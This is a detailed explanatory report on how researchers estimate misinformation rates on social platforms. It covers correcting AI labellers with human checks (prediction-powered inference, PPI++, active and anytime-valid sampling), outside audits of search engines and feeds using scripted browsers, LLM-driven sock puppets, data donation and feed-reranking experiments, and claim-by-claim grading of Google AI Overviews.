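These figures cover only five topics that attract false claims, and the researchers removed entertainment, sport and other irrelevant posts, so they do not mean that a quarter of what people watch on TikTok is false. Half of the keywords were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of misleading claims, such as "climate scam", and a different list would have produced different percentages.

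The second column shows how much the definition matters. X does slightly better than YouTube when borderline and abusive posts are left out, but worse when they are included. "Borderline" posts support a misleading narrative without stating an outright falsehood, so whether to count them is a matter of judgement. When two fact-checkers labelled the same post, they agreed 85% of the time. They disagreed most often over whether a post was credible or unverifiable, which affects neither column because both formulas treat the two categories alike.

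*Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) compares the size of different sources of error, using data from the project's first round in spring 2025. Counting only the error from sampling posts, the 95% interval for TikTok was 17.9% to 22.6%. Also allowing for the choice of keywords, by repeatedly redrawing the keyword list at random, widened it to 12.6% to 25.5%. Disagreement among fact-checkers hardly widened the intervals but raised most of the estimates. YouTube's rose from 6.8% to 8.3% because senior colleagues tended to find falsehoods that the first fact-checker had missed.

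The intervals published for the second round don't include the uncertainty from the choice of keywords, so the reported rise on TikTok, from about 20% to 25%, is less certain than it looks. YouTube's rise, from about 8.5% to 12%, could also come from a change in how the researchers collected videos, because they gained access to YouTube's official data interface for the second round. The large differences between platforms are more believable, since no plausible choice of keywords would put LinkedIn level with TikTok.

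The researchers asked all six platforms for a random sample of posts, citing their right to data under EU law, and only LinkedIn supplied one. X rejected their application. On Facebook, they could download posts only from pages with at least 15,000 likes or followers and from verified profiles with at least 25,000 followers. With view logs, they could have given every view a known chance of selection, as Pinterest does. Without those logs, a false post that matched none of their keywords, or that came from a small Facebook account, usually had no chance of entering the sample, however many people saw it.

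## Correcting AI labels with a small number of human checks

An AI judge can label every post on a platform, but its mistakes distort the total. The Rogan-Gladen correction removes the distortion using the judge's recall and false positive rate, which are hard to measure precisely. Prediction-powered inference estimates the distortion directly from a random sample of human checks, without needing those rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* as a general method that needs no assumptions about the AI. For simple averages, the formula is an older one that survey statisticians call the difference estimator, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch*.

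### The correction, worked through

Suppose an AI marks 12% of 100,000 posts as false, and people check 500 posts drawn at random.

| | People: false | People: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: false | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| AI: acceptable | 5 | 435 | 440 |
| Total | 45 | 455 | 500 |

With a label of 1 for false and 0 for acceptable, the estimate is:

Average AI label over all posts + average of (human label − AI label) over the checked posts

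Each of the 20 wrong flags counts as −1 and each of the 5 misses as +1. The total is −15, and dividing by 500 gives a correction of −3 percentage points. The estimate is therefore 12% − 3% = 9%.

The human labels alone also give 9%, since people found 45 false posts among 500, but adding the AI labels makes the estimate more precise. The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(variance/500). For the human labels, the variance is 0.09 × 0.91, or 0.082, which gives a margin of 2.5 points. For the differences between human and AI labels, the variance is only 0.049, because 475 of the 500 differences are zero, and the margin is 1.9 points. Without the AI, the auditor would need about 830 human checks to get the same margin.

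The corrected estimate improves on human labels alone by adjusting for an unusual sample. Suppose the 500 posts had, by chance, included 70 that the AI flagged instead of 60, with the same 25 mistakes. People would have found 55 false posts, and their labels alone would have put the rate at 11%. The corrected estimate would still have been 9%, because the AI's labels on all 100,000 posts show that the sample had too many flagged posts.

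*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that the bias can remain if auditors simply overwrite the AI's label wherever a person has checked it. In the example, fixing 25 labels out of 100,000 would move the AI's figure from 12% to 11.985%.

### When the AI is poor

The corrected estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the AI is. Over many random samples, the average of (human − AI) equals the human rate for all posts minus the AI rate for all posts. Adding the AI rate for all posts to this difference gives the human rate.

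The precision does depend on the AI. In 500 checks, an AI that flagged 12% of posts at random would wrongly flag about 55 posts and miss about 40. The correction would again be −3 points and the estimate 9%, but the margin would be 3.8 points, wider than the 2.5 from human labels alone, because the random flags add noise.

*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the AI a weight:

Human average in the sample + weight × (AI average over all posts − AI average in the sample)

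A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the AI labels. In the first example the best weight is about 0.66, because people judged 67% of the flagged posts false and 1% of the others, a difference of 66 points. Using that weight cuts the margin from 1.9 points to 1.7. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between human and AI labels. Here the correlation is 0.74 and its square is 0.55, so 500 checks combined with AI labels give about the same precision as 1,100 checks alone.

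*PPI++* described its intervals as ones that "always improve" on those from human labels alone. Mani and colleagues showed that this holds only as the number of human labels grows large, because the auditor has to use the same scarce labels to estimate how much weight to give the AI labels. For normally distributed data, the AI labels help only if their correlation with the human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 human labels and 0.04 with 500. Tuning the weight on the same labels used for the estimate also biases the estimate slightly and makes the intervals too narrow. The usual remedy is to tune on one half of the labels and estimate on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates.

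*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that training the AI on the checked posts causes a similar problem, because the AI then looks more accurate on those posts than it is elsewhere. In a simulation with 200 labels in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 87% of the time when the model had learned from the same labels. Keeping training and checking separate raised this to 94%.

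### How the correction methods compare

| Method | Bias | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels alone | Large, unless wrong flags and misses happen to cancel | Narrow, but often around the wrong value |
| Rogan-Gladen | Noticeable with very few checks, or with error rates from other content | Widest |
| Prediction-powered inference | None, if the checks are random | Can be wider than with human labels alone |
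| PPI++ | Slight, if the auditor tunes the weight on the same checks | Usually narrowest |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods by using each to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4's replies to those of three other models, where the true rates were known. They gave each method the human verdicts for a random tenth of the comparisons, about 40 to 50 labels, and repeated this 1,000 times. Intervals from AI labels alone nearly always contained the true rate in one case and never did in others. PPI++ intervals contained it close to the intended 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, largely because they were 76 to 96 points wide.

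PPI++ can still mislead when the judge is very weak. In Fiedler's biology test, where sharing one set of error rates had reversed the result, PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the gap between the two models. The true gap was 4.8 points, but the four estimates ranged from 13 to 15, and three of their intervals excluded the true value. The estimates shared much of their data, so one unlucky sample may explain all four overestimates.

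A related method, design-based supervised learning, trains a second model to predict the human label from the AI label and other features, then corrects that prediction. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) found that it usually beat prediction-powered inference at estimating how features of a text relate to its label. But on their misinformation corpus, design-based supervised learning did worse than human labels alone at every sample size, and they could not explain why. They also found both methods unstable with fewer than 200 human labels.

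### Choosing which posts people check

Random checks spend most of their effort on posts that the AI got right. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proposed checking more where the AI is unsure. Each post gets its own chance of a check, ideally in proportion to the size of the error the auditor expects there. The auditor then divides each correction by that chance:

Estimate = average over all posts of [AI label + (human label − AI label) ÷ chance of a check]

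The second term is zero for unchecked posts. Auditors use the same reweighting when they sample risky views more heavily. Suppose the AI is unsure about 10,000 of the 100,000 posts, and people check 250 of those and 250 of the other 90,000.

| | Posts | Checked | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Each check stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unsure | 10,000 | 250 | 85 | 18 | 40 posts |
| AI sure | 90,000 | 250 | 2 | 1 | 360 posts |

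The net correction is −67 × 40 for the first group and −1 × 360 for the second, a total of −3,040 posts. The estimate is again about 9%, but the margin falls to 1.4 points with the same 500 checks. In Zrnic and Candès's experiments, the method could use over 80% fewer labels than conventional sampling.

As in any probability sample, every post needs a known, non-zero chance of being checked by a person, including posts the AI labels with high confidence. The correction then needs no assumptions about the AI's errors, as *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) points out for this whole family of methods.

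Giving some posts a tiny chance of being checked is legitimate but risky. If the auditor checked one in 10,000 of the posts the AI labelled confidently, a single missed falsehood among those checked would add 10 points to the estimate. This happens in practice because language models are often overconfident. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found that checking by uncertainty could do worse than checking at random when the uncertainty scores were poor. They therefore blend the two methods, checking more at random when the scores are less reliable. On three text-labelling tasks, including estimating the share of news headlines that contained misinformation, the blend was essentially never worse than either method alone.

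### Stopping when the result looks good

An auditor who pays for each check will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable when used this way. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the truth if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and calculates once. If the auditor calculates an interval at ten equally spaced points during sampling, the chance that at least one of them misses is about 19%. A company that wants to report a rate below 10% could keep checking until an interval happened to fall below 10%, then stop.

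An anytime-valid interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every look, no matter how many times the auditor looks. The auditor can therefore stop at any time, for any reason. One way to construct such an interval uses imaginary bets. For every possible rate, a gambler starts with $1 and bets against that rate, at odds that would be fair if it were the true one. Fair bets have no expected profit, so the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 with them is at most one in 20. The interval contains every rate against which the gambler has not yet reached $20, so the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being excluded.

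*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines such intervals with adaptive checking. It tests the method on news headlines that people had labelled as misinformation or real, and that three inexpensive AI judges (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) had each scored. The method began with random checks, used those labels to estimate which headlines had the least predictable human verdicts, and then checked such headlines more often. It needed 616 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, compared with 742 for the best competing method, an anytime-valid version of Li and colleagues' blend.

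The freedom to stop at any time substantially widens the interval for a given number of labels. With the ordinary formula, about 380 human labels and no AI would give an equally narrow interval, if the auditor chose the number in advance and checked the result only once. The method therefore suits continuous monitoring much better than a one-off audit with a fixed budget.

Gao and colleagues also simulated simpler rules for choosing checks. Checking where the judges were undecided did about as well as checking at random, but checking where they disagreed did, surprisingly, markedly worse. Disagreement can be a poor warning sign because if one judge is always stricter than another, they will disagree often, yet their scores together may still predict the human verdict well. All three judges can also agree on a post that people find hard to judge.

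The headline corpus is 55% misinformation, a much higher share than people see in a feed. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that 2.7% of random posts on the social network Bluesky were unsafe, counting all kinds of harmful content. An interval 10 points wide would be nearly useless for estimating a rate that low.

Rare content needs far more checks, but choosing them well should also help most there. If the content's true rate is 0.1%, estimating that rate to within a fifth of its value would take about 96,000 random human checks. Adding labels from the previous section's AI labeller, which has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, would reduce this to about 55,000 if the labels were given the best weight. An auditor who also knew how best to divide the checks between flagged and unflagged posts would need only about 11,500, with about 1,000 of them on flagged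 posts. These are ideal figures, because a real auditor would have to learn the best division along the way.

### What the correction takes for granted

All these methods move the AI's average towards what the human checkers would say. If the checkers wrongly called 2% of acceptable posts false, the 9% in the example would become almost 11%, and further checks by the same people would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

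*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) combines labels from an AI, ordinary coders and an expert. The coders label a random sample, and the expert labels part of it, more often where the coders disagree but sometimes where they agree. The method uses the expert's labels to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the AI's. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, this gave 10–17% less error than using the expert's labels alone. The expert's labels are correct only by definition, so for contested political claims, the problem of who decides remains and now applies to the choice of expert.

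The correction can also become wrong when the AI or the content changes. Suppose the company updates its AI so that wrong flags and misses now cancel out, and the AI marks 9% of posts false. An auditor who keeps subtracting last month's 3 points will report 6%, when the true share is 9%. New rumours can also make the old correction wrong, even if the AI hasn't changed. Gao and colleagues assume that the content stays stable, so their guarantee about stopping at any time does not cover an audit that runs through an election campaign. The auditor needs new random checks for each period and each version of the AI.

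Adversaries can look for wording that the AI confidently accepts. If they posted 360 false posts in such wording, each with the one-in-360 chance of being checked from the example, there would be a 37% chance that people checked none of them. If one were caught, it would count as 360. The estimate stays right on average, provided that nobody can predict which posts people will check, but it gets noisier. Gao and colleagues simulated something close to this by making all the judges fail together on about 8% of items, and their intervals still contained the truth at the stated rate. But that failure was fixed in advance, and a real adversary could keep adjusting. The platform must not know which posts are selected either, or it could take special care with them.

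### From the average to the individual post

Lowering an estimate from 12% to 9% does not help someone whose post the AI wrongly flagged. In the two-group example, the checks imply that about 5,200 of the 100,000 posts have wrong labels, and the human checkers saw only 106 of those wrong labels.

A platform can fix more of the AI's errors by routing, which means letting the AI decide the posts it is sure about and sending the rest to people. If reviewers read all 10,000 posts the AI was unsure about, a tenth of the total, and made no mistakes, they would correct about 4,120 of the 5,200 errors, or 79%. This depends on the AI being unsure about the posts it gets wrong. Squared error may therefore be a better guide than accuracy when choosing a model for routing, because it penalizes confident mistakes more than unsure ones.

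*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, two models built for content moderation. Their confidence matched their accuracy better than that of general-purpose models, and they raised fewer false alarms, but they missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items, respectively. Routing uncertain items to human reviewers would catch only the misses a model was unsure about. Bluesky already combines AI with human moderators. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports that its researchers agreed with most of Bluesky's decisions, and judged 83.7% of the posts it had moderated to be unsafe. They also found unsafe posts in a random sample, so harmful content still gets through. Both studies concern harmful content in general, so routing could work better or worse for false claims.

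Routing also biases the sample if the auditor uses only the reviewed posts, because posts the AI labeled confidently are never checked. The auditor can fix this by also sending reviewers a few of those posts, chosen at random. In the example, reviewing all 10,000 unsure posts and 250 of the others would reduce the margin to 1.2 points. The auditor could also estimate that about 1,080 of the confident labels were still wrong, but could not tell which ones.

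## Testing search engines and feeds from outside

Most researchers have no access to a platform's own records, so they test it through the pages that users see, in four main ways.

| Method | Who does the browsing | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted search | Automated browsers with no history | What does the search engine return for this query, at this time and place? |
| Sock puppets | Artificial accounts or browser profiles | How do the results change when the user appears to be someone else? |
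| Data donation | Volunteers whose software records what they see | What did these people see? |
| Feed re-ranking | Volunteers whose software changes what they see | How does a different feed affect people? |

### Searching from a clean browser

Ulloa and colleagues' software for scripted searches first deletes a browser's cookies, history and stored data, so earlier browsing can't influence the results. At the start of the next minute, every browser in the experiment enters its query, scrolls and clicks through the results, and saves each page in full. The software then wipes the browser again, and the cycle repeats every seven minutes. In the most complete round, 360 browsers saved about 3,170 pages per cycle.

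The researchers run the searches in all the browsers at the same moment because results can change within hours. They also run several machines with identical settings to measure noise. If two identical browsers in Zurich differ in one link out of ten, a one-link difference between Zurich and Paris is no evidence that location matters.

Search engines try to block automated browsing. Yandex, the largest Russian search engine, shows captchas after a small number of text or news searches from one internet address, so the researchers collected only its first page of results. Google detected their Chrome browsers more often than their Firefox ones. The researchers had each machine rotate through all the search engines, so that one blocked or broken machine wouldn't remove all the data for a single engine. Auditors also have to check that the engine answered the query they entered, since one engine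 changed "protesta", Spanish for "protest", to "protestant".

*Algorithmically Curated Lies*, by Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues, used scripted searches to study a false story that the United States was funding biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Pro-Kremlin sources used the story to justify the Russian invasion. On the morning and evening of two consecutive days in June 2022, 84 automated browsers in Paris, Frankfurt and Zurich searched Google, Bing and Yandex for "ukraine biolabs" in English, German, Ukrainian and Russian. Coders then judged whether each page among the top ten ordinary links promoted the story, debunked it or mentioned it without taking a clear position.

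Across all languages, 33% of results on Google, 44% on Bing and 70% on Yandex promoted the false story or mentioned it without debunking it. On Google, 10% of results for the German query promoted it, compared with 64% for the Russian query. The researchers attribute this difference to search engines favouring news outlets, because the state controls many of the largest Russian-language ones. Russian state-sponsored sources supplied 43% of Google's results for the Russian query. A preference for established news outlets can therefore suppress a false story in one language and spread it in another.

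The repeated rounds were also useful because a single round could have given a misleadingly high or low figure. On Yandex, about 55% of results for the Ukrainian query promoted the story on the first morning. By the second evening, the figure had fallen to 12.5% in Zurich, 4.7% in Frankfurt and zero in Paris.

The audit is weaker evidence about small differences. Its 15,957 results contained only 381 distinct pages, so a few pages could change a percentage substantially. The odds of finding a page that promoted the story were 11% higher from Germany than from Switzerland, a difference too small to rely on. The audit also tested only one query and predates the AI Overviews that now appear above many of Google's links.

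A later audit covered more topics. *Search Results Supporting Russian Propaganda on Russian and Western Search Engines* (Bruns, 2026) describes a conference talk by Makhortykh about searches on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex in January 2024. The team worded its queries both neutrally and in the style of Russian propaganda. The propaganda-style queries returned somewhat more results that supported the propaganda. Location made no difference, and neither did language, except for Russian.

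### How the wording of a query changes the results

The effect of wording was much larger in an audit of TikTok search. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) created 30 new accounts, each simulating the same 45-year-old woman in the United States. A language model wrote 84 queries about breast cancer, using post titles from a Reddit forum for patients as examples of how people talk about it.

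Some queries used medical language, such as "core needle biopsy breast". Others were for patients' experiences, such as "women sharing chemo stories". The rest were about alternative medicine or distrust of doctors, such as "refused chemo breast cancer". Five accounts ran each query, and the software collected up to 25 videos per search. Over one week in May 2026, this produced 9,020 results, 7,199 of them about cancer. The table shows the share of these cancer results that an AI judge labelled as possible misinformation.

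| Type of query | About a new symptom | About treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Patients' experiences | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Alternative medicine or distrust | 54.1% | 53.5% |

The queries about patients' experiences in the middle row also use everyday language, so everyday language alone can't explain the high rates in the last row. The worst query was "natural ways to reduce breast lump", where the judge flagged 87 of 94 results. Cleaning up only the first few results would not help much, because the rate for alternative-medicine queries about symptoms was 64% in the top five places and still 49% in places 11 to 25.

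The AI judge, GPT-5.4-nano, labelled one screenshot from each video, with the comments hidden. The researchers compared its labels with human ones on 50 videos. The judge flagged 16 of the 19 videos that people had marked as misinformation (a recall of 84%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 31 (a false positive rate of about 10%).

That false positive rate is higher than the 6–7% of medical results that the judge flagged. Correcting for these error rates with the Rogan-Gladen formula would raise the 54% for alternative medicine to about 60% and take the medical figures below zero. The judge must have made fewer false positives on ordinary results, since it flagged only 3–4% of the results about patients' experiences, but 50 checks are too few to show how many fewer. So the large gap between types of query is probably real, but the audit doesn't establish how much misinformation medical queries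 return, or even that they return much. A few hundred human checks on randomly chosen medical results would help settle this.

The choice of queries affects the overall rate of 21.8%, as the choice of keywords did in Science Feedback's study, and nobody outside TikTok knows how often people type these queries. The researchers also left out people who don't yet know what they are looking for, who may be the easiest to influence.

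Auditors can find more realistic queries by collecting the suggestions that a search engine offers as people type. Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, started with the names of 55 German politicians. They added each letter of the alphabet, recorded Google's suggestions, and entered those as new queries, continuing to a depth of eight. This produced 21,407 suggestions in two days. Suggestions are based partly on what people have searched for, so they should be closer to real queries than a researcher's guesses. But search engines filter out some harmful suggestions, and the lists don't show how many people typed each one.

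### Artificial users with a history

A new account shows what a newcomer would see, but feeds depend heavily on what a user has done before. Researchers therefore give each sock puppet a history by having it visit chosen sites, watch chosen videos or follow chosen accounts. They then compare what the platform shows each one.

Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic content selection in Switzerland*, had browsers visit the websites of Swiss politicians and news outlets with different political leanings, then search Google and YouTube for information about COVID-19 and the Holocaust. Browsing history made little difference to how much misinformation the searches returned. The date of the search and the wording of the query mattered more. Up to 40% of Google's results for queries such as "corona-lüge" ("corona lie") supported misinformation.

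These visits took place on other companies' websites, so a history on the platform itself could still affect the results. Ulloa and colleagues cite earlier work in which YouTube's results on misinformation topics changed after artificial users built up a viewing history there.

Ordinary sock puppets follow a script, which makes their behaviour predictable and unlike a person's. They also make it hard to identify why two accounts see different content. Suppose an auditor creates one X account for a young progressive woman who likes left-wing posts and another for an older conservative man who likes right-wing ones. If X shows them different posts, the auditor can't tell whether their ages, genders or likes caused the difference.

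In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems by comparing X accounts that had the same persona. They wrote 14 personas based on US census and survey data and created 80 accounts for each. They used GPT-4o to read each post and choose, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

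The researchers gave all 80 accounts the same instructions and randomly assigned them to four groups of 20. The first group showed X the persona's own age, gender and location. Each of the other groups changed one detail. The second showed a different birth date, the third a name suggesting a different gender, and the fourth an internet address in a different place. Because the instructions were identical, any difference between the groups beyond chance must start with X's response to the changed detail.

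The 1,120 accounts ran for 24 days from Election Day in November 2024 and recorded more than 200,000 views of posts. Changing age, gender or location had no clear effect on average across all personas. Two of 18 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, but neither was after correcting for the number of tests.

Within individual personas, 26 of 252 comparisons passed the threshold, about twice as many as chance would produce. Joint tests of all a measure's persona-level effects also showed more variation than chance would explain. X therefore seems to respond to these details in ways that differ between types of user and cancel out in the average. But 20 accounts per group are too few to reliably identify which users X treats differently.

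Each account also divided its time between X's algorithmic "For You" feed and its chronological "Following" feed. Toxic posts were 39% more common in "For You", making up about 5.4% of posts there compared with 3.9% in "Following". Right-leaning posts were 23% more common in "For You", while left-leaning posts showed no significant change. Left-leaning personas saw 80% more toxic posts in "For You", but there was no clear difference for right-leaning personas.

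These comparisons between feeds depend more on whether GPT-4o behaves like a person. Its habits should largely cancel out when the researchers compare copies of the same persona, but not in the figures for toxic posts, because the agents' likes and follows helped to shape the feed. The instructions also pushed the agents to do something active at least once every five posts, and many people scroll for much longer without doing so. "For You" also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

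To avoid detection, the researchers spread out the creation of accounts and added pauses between actions. X still temporarily locked some of the accounts until the researchers' software answered a verification email. Auditors have to check that such locks don't affect one group more than another, and the researchers found no sign that they did.

Results also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier sock-puppet studies of what personalises TikTok's feed and found significant changes after three years. Watching a video now had the strongest effect. Choosing a different measure could also reverse the findings. The work took about nine person-months. Morosini and colleagues' figures may no longer hold either, because X published its Grok-based ranking code more than a year after their accounts ran.

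### Recording what real people see

Data donation uses real users' behaviour instead of artificial behaviour. Consenting volunteers install a browser extension that records the posts a platform shows them and how they interact with each one. Researchers then classify the posts and calculate the share of each type.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gathered the largest collection of this kind among recent studies for *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Over six months, they recorded 196 million items that volunteers saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, along with 84 million likes, shares and other actions. Scripted accounts can't supply such data because nobody knows in advance how a real person's follows, likes and habits will combine.

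But volunteers differ from other users. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. Of those, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.

Recruitment can affect the results even more directly. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recorded the X feeds of volunteers during the US election campaign. About 11% of the posts in those feeds expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents. The researchers had admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, so the share for all X users is probably lower.

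Auditors also have less control over volunteers than over scripted searches. They can't make every volunteer search for the same thing in the same minute, and two volunteers may see different posts because they follow different people. To find out how the ranking itself affects people, researchers have to change it for a randomly chosen group of volunteers and leave it unchanged for the rest.

### Experiments that change the feed

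Piccardi and colleagues reordered participants' X feeds without X's help, in a study published in *Science* (Stanford University, 2025). When a participant opened X, a browser extension intercepted the feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. The server then returned the feed in a new order, which added about three seconds the first time someone opened it.

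The researchers ran two experiments at once, with 1,256 participants in total. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen treatment group. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics. Both experiments had three days of normal browsing, then seven days of the changed feed.

People rated their feelings towards supporters of the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 points warmer than the control group (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1), and seeing more made them 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger while scrolling, on a 100-point scale, but their emotions after the experiment did not differ significantly from the control group's. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their use of X, so it is unlikely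 that many adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

The two effects are about the same size, although one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other saw 23% more. If the effect were proportional to the change in exposure, the first would be about four times as large as the second. The intervals are too wide to show whether this mismatch is real or due to chance.

Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last. They randomly assigned 9,386 participants to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives that ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. One alternative ranked compassionate and well-reasoned posts higher and insults and outrage lower. Another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

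Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100. On the researchers' main index of political hostility, the effect was 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The researchers had planned to test ten outcomes, so one small effect that was barely significant at the 5% level would be weak evidence alone. It is more convincing because all five alternatives had effects in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect.

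With the changes, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, especially those who saw added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The added news had no significant effect on what people knew about current events.

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, run with Meta's cooperation, had found no effect on polarisation. They replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, or ranked posts from like-minded sources lower. These changes may have been too blunt to affect polarisation, because a chronological feed can contain plenty of hostile posts.

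Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. It had no detectable effect on which party they supported.

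Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. An experiment that only removes an algorithm can therefore find no effect even if the algorithm changed people's views when they first used it. Nature Asia makes this point about the earlier studies, which couldn't show whether participants' previous exposure had already shaped their opinions.

These experiments measured political feelings, opinions and knowledge of the news. None tested whether a different ranking makes people believe more false claims, which is what an auditor of misinformation most wants to know. Such a test would be hard to run ethically if it spread new falsehoods on a live platform.

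*Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that could reduce that risk. It displays invented posts inside a participant's view of Reddit and stops the participant's votes and comments on those posts from reaching the site. In a test with 219 people, neither the type of post nor a warning in advance made a significant difference to how convincing this looked. The test could rule out only fairly large differences, of half a standard deviation or more.

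### How much depends on the user

Someone who types "refused chemo breast cancer" wants different videos from someone who types "port care during chemotherapy". Part of the roughly eightfold difference in the TikTok audit therefore reflects what the imagined user searched for. Kuznetsova and colleagues cite research finding that searches leading to junk news sites were mainly navigational, meaning that people were already looking for those sites. Stray and colleagues cite several studies in which most users rarely encountered untrustworthy content.

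An auditor who searches for conspiracy theories and finds them has shown that the platform supplies them on request. This doesn't show that the algorithm pushes them on people who would otherwise have avoided them, as is commonly claimed. To support that claim, an auditor has to keep the user's behaviour the same and change the algorithm, or compare the feed with what the same person would have seen without the algorithm.

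The user's choice doesn't remove the platform's responsibility, however. TikTok still decides which videos to show for a query about refusing chemotherapy, and it could include advice from cancer doctors. The audit found no sign that TikTok was more careful with queries about treatment than with those about a new symptom, although a patient who acts on bad treatment advice may not be able to undo the harm.

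The algorithm also influences whom users choose to follow. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following them after the researchers switched that feed off. The activists' posts then appeared in the chronological feed, as if the users had chosen them independently. An auditor who compares the two feeds of a long-standing X user will therefore tend to underestimate the algorithm's influence. Morosini and colleagues' comparison has a similar weakness, because their agents chose whom to follow from accounts that X had suggested.

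## Checking AI-written search answers claim by claim

Auditors can collect Google's AI Overviews with the same clean browsers they use for search results, but overviews are harder to grade. A link can get a single grade, whereas an overview may contain a dozen claims, some right and some wrong, and the pages it cites may support only a few of them. Auditors therefore split each overview into individual claims and check each one against the cited pages.

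### From an answer to a list of verdicts

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 searches in March and April 2026, using queries trending in the United States. Of these, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an AI Overview. The researchers' software saved each overview's text and links, then downloaded the cited pages.

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then split each overview into about 13 claims on average. Each claim had to state one fact and make sense on its own, so "it starts on Thursday" would become "the 2026 NFL Draft starts on Thursday". The model left out headings, opinions and advice.

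Two people checked this step on 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims broke the rules, but the model had missed 273 facts, about a sixth of the total, and facts missed at this step never reach the judge. In one of the paper's examples, the overview names four channels that will broadcast the draft, but the list of claims leaves out ESPN.

The same model then compared each claim with the text of all the cited pages it had, and chose one of five labels.

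| Label | Share of claims | Claim in an overview | What the cited pages contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same statement |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. | That time, but for the 2025 ceremony |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | One page gave 2023, another 2024 |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon | The craft loops around the Moon without entering orbit |
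| Omitted | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 | No mention of AXS |

Xu and colleagues counted claims with either of the first two labels as supported. These made up 89.0% of the 98,020 claims, and the other 11.0% were unsupported. Of all claims, 4.1% were contradicted by a cited page or had pages that contradicted one another, and 7.0% were not addressed by any page the software had retrieved. Deciding whether a claim is supported is partly a matter of judgement, as the Oscars example shows.

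Auditors have to save Google's AI overviews because the text keeps changing. When the same query produced overviews on different days, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of comparisons.

### Correct and grounded are different

A claim is grounded if its cited source supports it. Suppose an overview states that grapes can poison dogs and cites a page about pruning grapevines. The claim is correct but ungrounded. If the overview instead calls grapes a healthy treat for dogs and cites a blog that makes the same mistake, the claim is grounded but false.

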